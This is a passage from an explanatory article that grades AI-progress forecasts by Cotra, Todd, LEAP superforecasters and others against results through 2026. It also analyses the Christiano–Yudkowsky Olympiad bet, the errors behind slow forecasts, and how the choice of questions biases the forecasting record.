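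The update also lists clear misses. The public was less concerned about AI than the scenario predicted, at least according to the chosen poll, and China's government had apparently not merged its companies' AI projects.

The forecasters pushed their expected dates later during 2025. Then, in early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

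### Cotra's time horizon and Todd's review

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth looked faster. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly in February, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, much closer to the original forecast, though it used new tasks.

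Cotra had less success with mathematics. Cotra listed tasks that AI probably wouldn't manage by the end of 2026, and was about 80% confident about each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came eight months later. Another was to make a high-quality text adventure or visual novel. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year check of the list, found that AI clearly couldn't do this yet.

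Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines some of his figures with LEAP's.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 7% chance (Todd) | Solved in September 2026 |
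| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Leading companies' yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Open; Todd thinks it may be too high |

Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters did not expect scores of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems until 2030.

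Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That allowance is generous, because a forecast would still count as accurate if progress took up to three times as long as predicted.

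### Forecasts that were too fast

Several famous predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a success. It marked four as missed:

- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
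- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025

These forecasts failed in different ways. Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about timing and how widely the change would spread, since agents were writing most or all of some programmers' code by the end of that year. Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on the definition of joining the workforce, just as Karpathy and Willison's disagreement depended on the definition of an agent. Hinton's prediction missed by much more. Five years after the date he gave, hospitals still employ radiologists, even though software has become good at reading many kinds of scan.

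Most other forecasters were more cautious about the economy. Todd says he and most others expected no large effects on employment or national output by late 2026, and that there have been none. Forecasters did underestimate AI companies' revenue, but a company's sales can multiply and still be too small to affect a national economy.

Longer lists of forecasts commonly show mixed results when graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and finds three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would become less important. Neither tally shows much about skill, because the predictions have no stated probabilities and a list of safe predictions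 would score better than a list of bold ones.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth and abrupt progress

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers of AI risk, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano argued that before anyone had an AI that could transform the world, people would have a slightly worse one. That version would already be very profitable, so investors would fund it heavily, and economic growth would speed up over several years. Yudkowsky thought an AI could pass a threshold, as human ancestors once did, and gain abilities that its slightly weaker predecessors lacked, in which case earlier economic trends would give little warning.

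Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about events that might be decades away, so they looked for a nearer test and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

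One can score two such forecasts by dividing the probabilities they gave to the actual result, usually taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit. If not, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits. Christiano stood to gain less because both thought a gold medal unlikely.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, exactly the gold-medal cutoff. Someone who had found Yudkowsky and Christiano equally credible should therefore have moved to two-to-one odds in Yudkowsky's favour on this test alone. Christiano's more specific doubt held up better, since no AI solved problem 6, usually the hardest, that year.

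The narrow result also shows a weakness in the question. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals "a fickle metric", because the cutoff depends only on how well the human contestants do. If the problems had been slightly easier for people, the same AI could have missed gold, which would have won Christiano the bet.

The medal is even weaker evidence about the original debate. DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, an intermediate step of the kind Christiano would have expected. Yudkowsky's probability was better, but gradual improvement that came early would have produced the same result as a sudden jump. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so he treated the medal mainly as evidence about when such AI would arrive.

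### Three errors behind the slow forecasts

Many forecasters expected progress to return to its older rate. The clearest example is the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, which asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, compared with a starting figure of 1.5 hours.

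METR's original long-run doubling time for 80% horizons was 204 days. At that rate, a 1.5-hour horizon would grow to 3.6 hours by 31 December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. With the 131-day doubling time that METR had published in January for 50% horizons, it would grow to 5.8 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

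In early 2025 it was reasonable to expect a return to the old rate, when the first gains from reasoning models could have been temporary. Todd says his own forecasts from that time often lay halfway between the two trends. By April 2026, another year of fast growth had made that expectation harder to defend.

Another error was to treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled the share of problems it solves. Todd writes that this step is the same size as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are a better measure because they also allow for slower gains near 100%. The table compares odds that double each period with a score that rises by two points each period.

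| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% |
| Two points added | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

The first two scores are the same in both rows, so a forecaster with only those scores can't tell the rows apart. Even on the correct scale, extending the trend would have given too low a forecast for FrontierMath. The best score rose from 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by 2.2. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 60%, but AI reached 94% in nine months. In January 2026, Cotra extended Epoch AI's general capabilities index and came closer, with an estimate of about 80% for the end of the year.

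Forecasters also doubted that methods that worked on one kind of problem would work on another. When Steinhardt's contest opened, researchers had tested MATH only on models that answered without writing out much reasoning, and MATH's creators had warned that progress would be slow if models only got bigger. Minerva later combined written reasoning with much more mathematical training text. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI noted that AI systems lacked creativity and that reinforcement learning relied on problems with short answers, while the Olympiad requires full proofs. AI still performed at medal level that year.

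Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem because he had the same doubt. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

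Such doubts are sometimes right. Progress on altered images was slower than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, and AI that could read scans still could not do the whole of a radiologist's job. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI because computers can check so much of the work.

### Trend lines and expert judgement

Across all 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

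Most of those questions were not about AI benchmarks, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark. The result therefore supports starting from a trend more than it supports ignoring experts.

Extrapolating a trend works best for a quantity with a long record and room to grow, such as the time horizon. Extending its long-run trend would have given slightly under 20 hours for the end of 2026, not far below METR's 27. Extrapolation works poorly when scores are near their maximum. Some forecasters for SWE-bench Verified reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and their forecasts were too high. It also works poorly when scores have barely changed, as with MATH in 2021, or when there is no earlier data, as with Millennium Prize problems. In those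 cases, a forecaster has to judge which methods might work and who will combine them, as Steinhardt did successfully in 2022.

Hindsight makes extrapolation look easier than it was, because someone who already knows the result can pick assumptions that lead to it. Whether METR's chart predicts the Olympiad medal, for example, depends on the assumptions used. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, and contestants get 90 minutes per problem on average. If companies have models six months before releasing them, and horizons in mathematics double every three months, then three doublings between o3 and the contest give 160 minutes, more than enough. With no hidden lead and a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have reached only 27 minutes.

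### A surprise is not a discontinuity

AI Impacts' study of past technologies gives a rough base rate for breaks in a trend. In fewer than forty trends, the group found ten jumps that each equaled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The atomic bomb, for instance, released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. If the trends covered a century each on average, there was one large jump for every 400 years that a trend ran, and one jump of any size for every 60 or so. The rate for an ordinary trend should be lower, because the group was looking for cases with jumps.

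The prior probability of a large break in any particular AI trend in a given year should therefore be low. A smaller break in one of dozens of benchmarks would be less surprising.

Forecasting errors can't show whether a trend broke, because they measure how far an outcome was from people's expectations, not from the earlier trend. The record score on the MATH benchmark reached 50% three years before Hypermind's forecasters expected it to. Part of that error reflected a real jump, from 7% to 50% in one publication, but Google had combined several known improvements before reporting a score. If Google had published a score after adding each improvement, the record would have risen in steps, and the forecast for June 2022 would have been just as wrong.

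The 28-year error on Millennium Prize problems is even harder to interpret. A problem is either solved or unsolved, so a gradual rise in mathematical ability produces no visible result until the proof. The survey's 2054 date wasn't extrapolated from measured data, so there is no trend from which to calculate a jump. Scores on FrontierMath had already been rising for almost two years. An error this large could result from either a sharp break in mathematical ability or fast, continuous growth.

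### How the choice of questions affects the record

Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, because tests that models already pass are of little use. Forecasters in contests then predict the best score to date, which cannot fall. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. On such questions, even sensible forecasters will make their largest errors by predicting too little progress.

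Many of the results concern mathematics (MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem), so a forecaster who misjudged one would probably misjudge the rest. Together they are much weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which cover a wider range of subjects, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

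Choosing different questions can reverse the overall verdict on past forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be the boldest, and finds that four out of five failed. This is compatible with Todd's finding that most forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, because the two collections contain different people and different kinds of claim.

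Timing also biases the record. Even if forecasters predict too early a date as often as too late a one, after a few years they will seem to have predicted every date too late, because the only long-range forecasts with a known answer will be those whose events came sooner than expected. The Millennium Prize forecast for 2054 already has an answer, while a forecast of 2050 for an event that happens in 2060 won't count as a failure until 2050. Questions with a fixed near-term date avoid this problem, and their record is less one-sided. Forecasters badly underestimated AI performance on MATH for 2022, but the AI Digest's participants were close on most benchmarks for 2025 and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.
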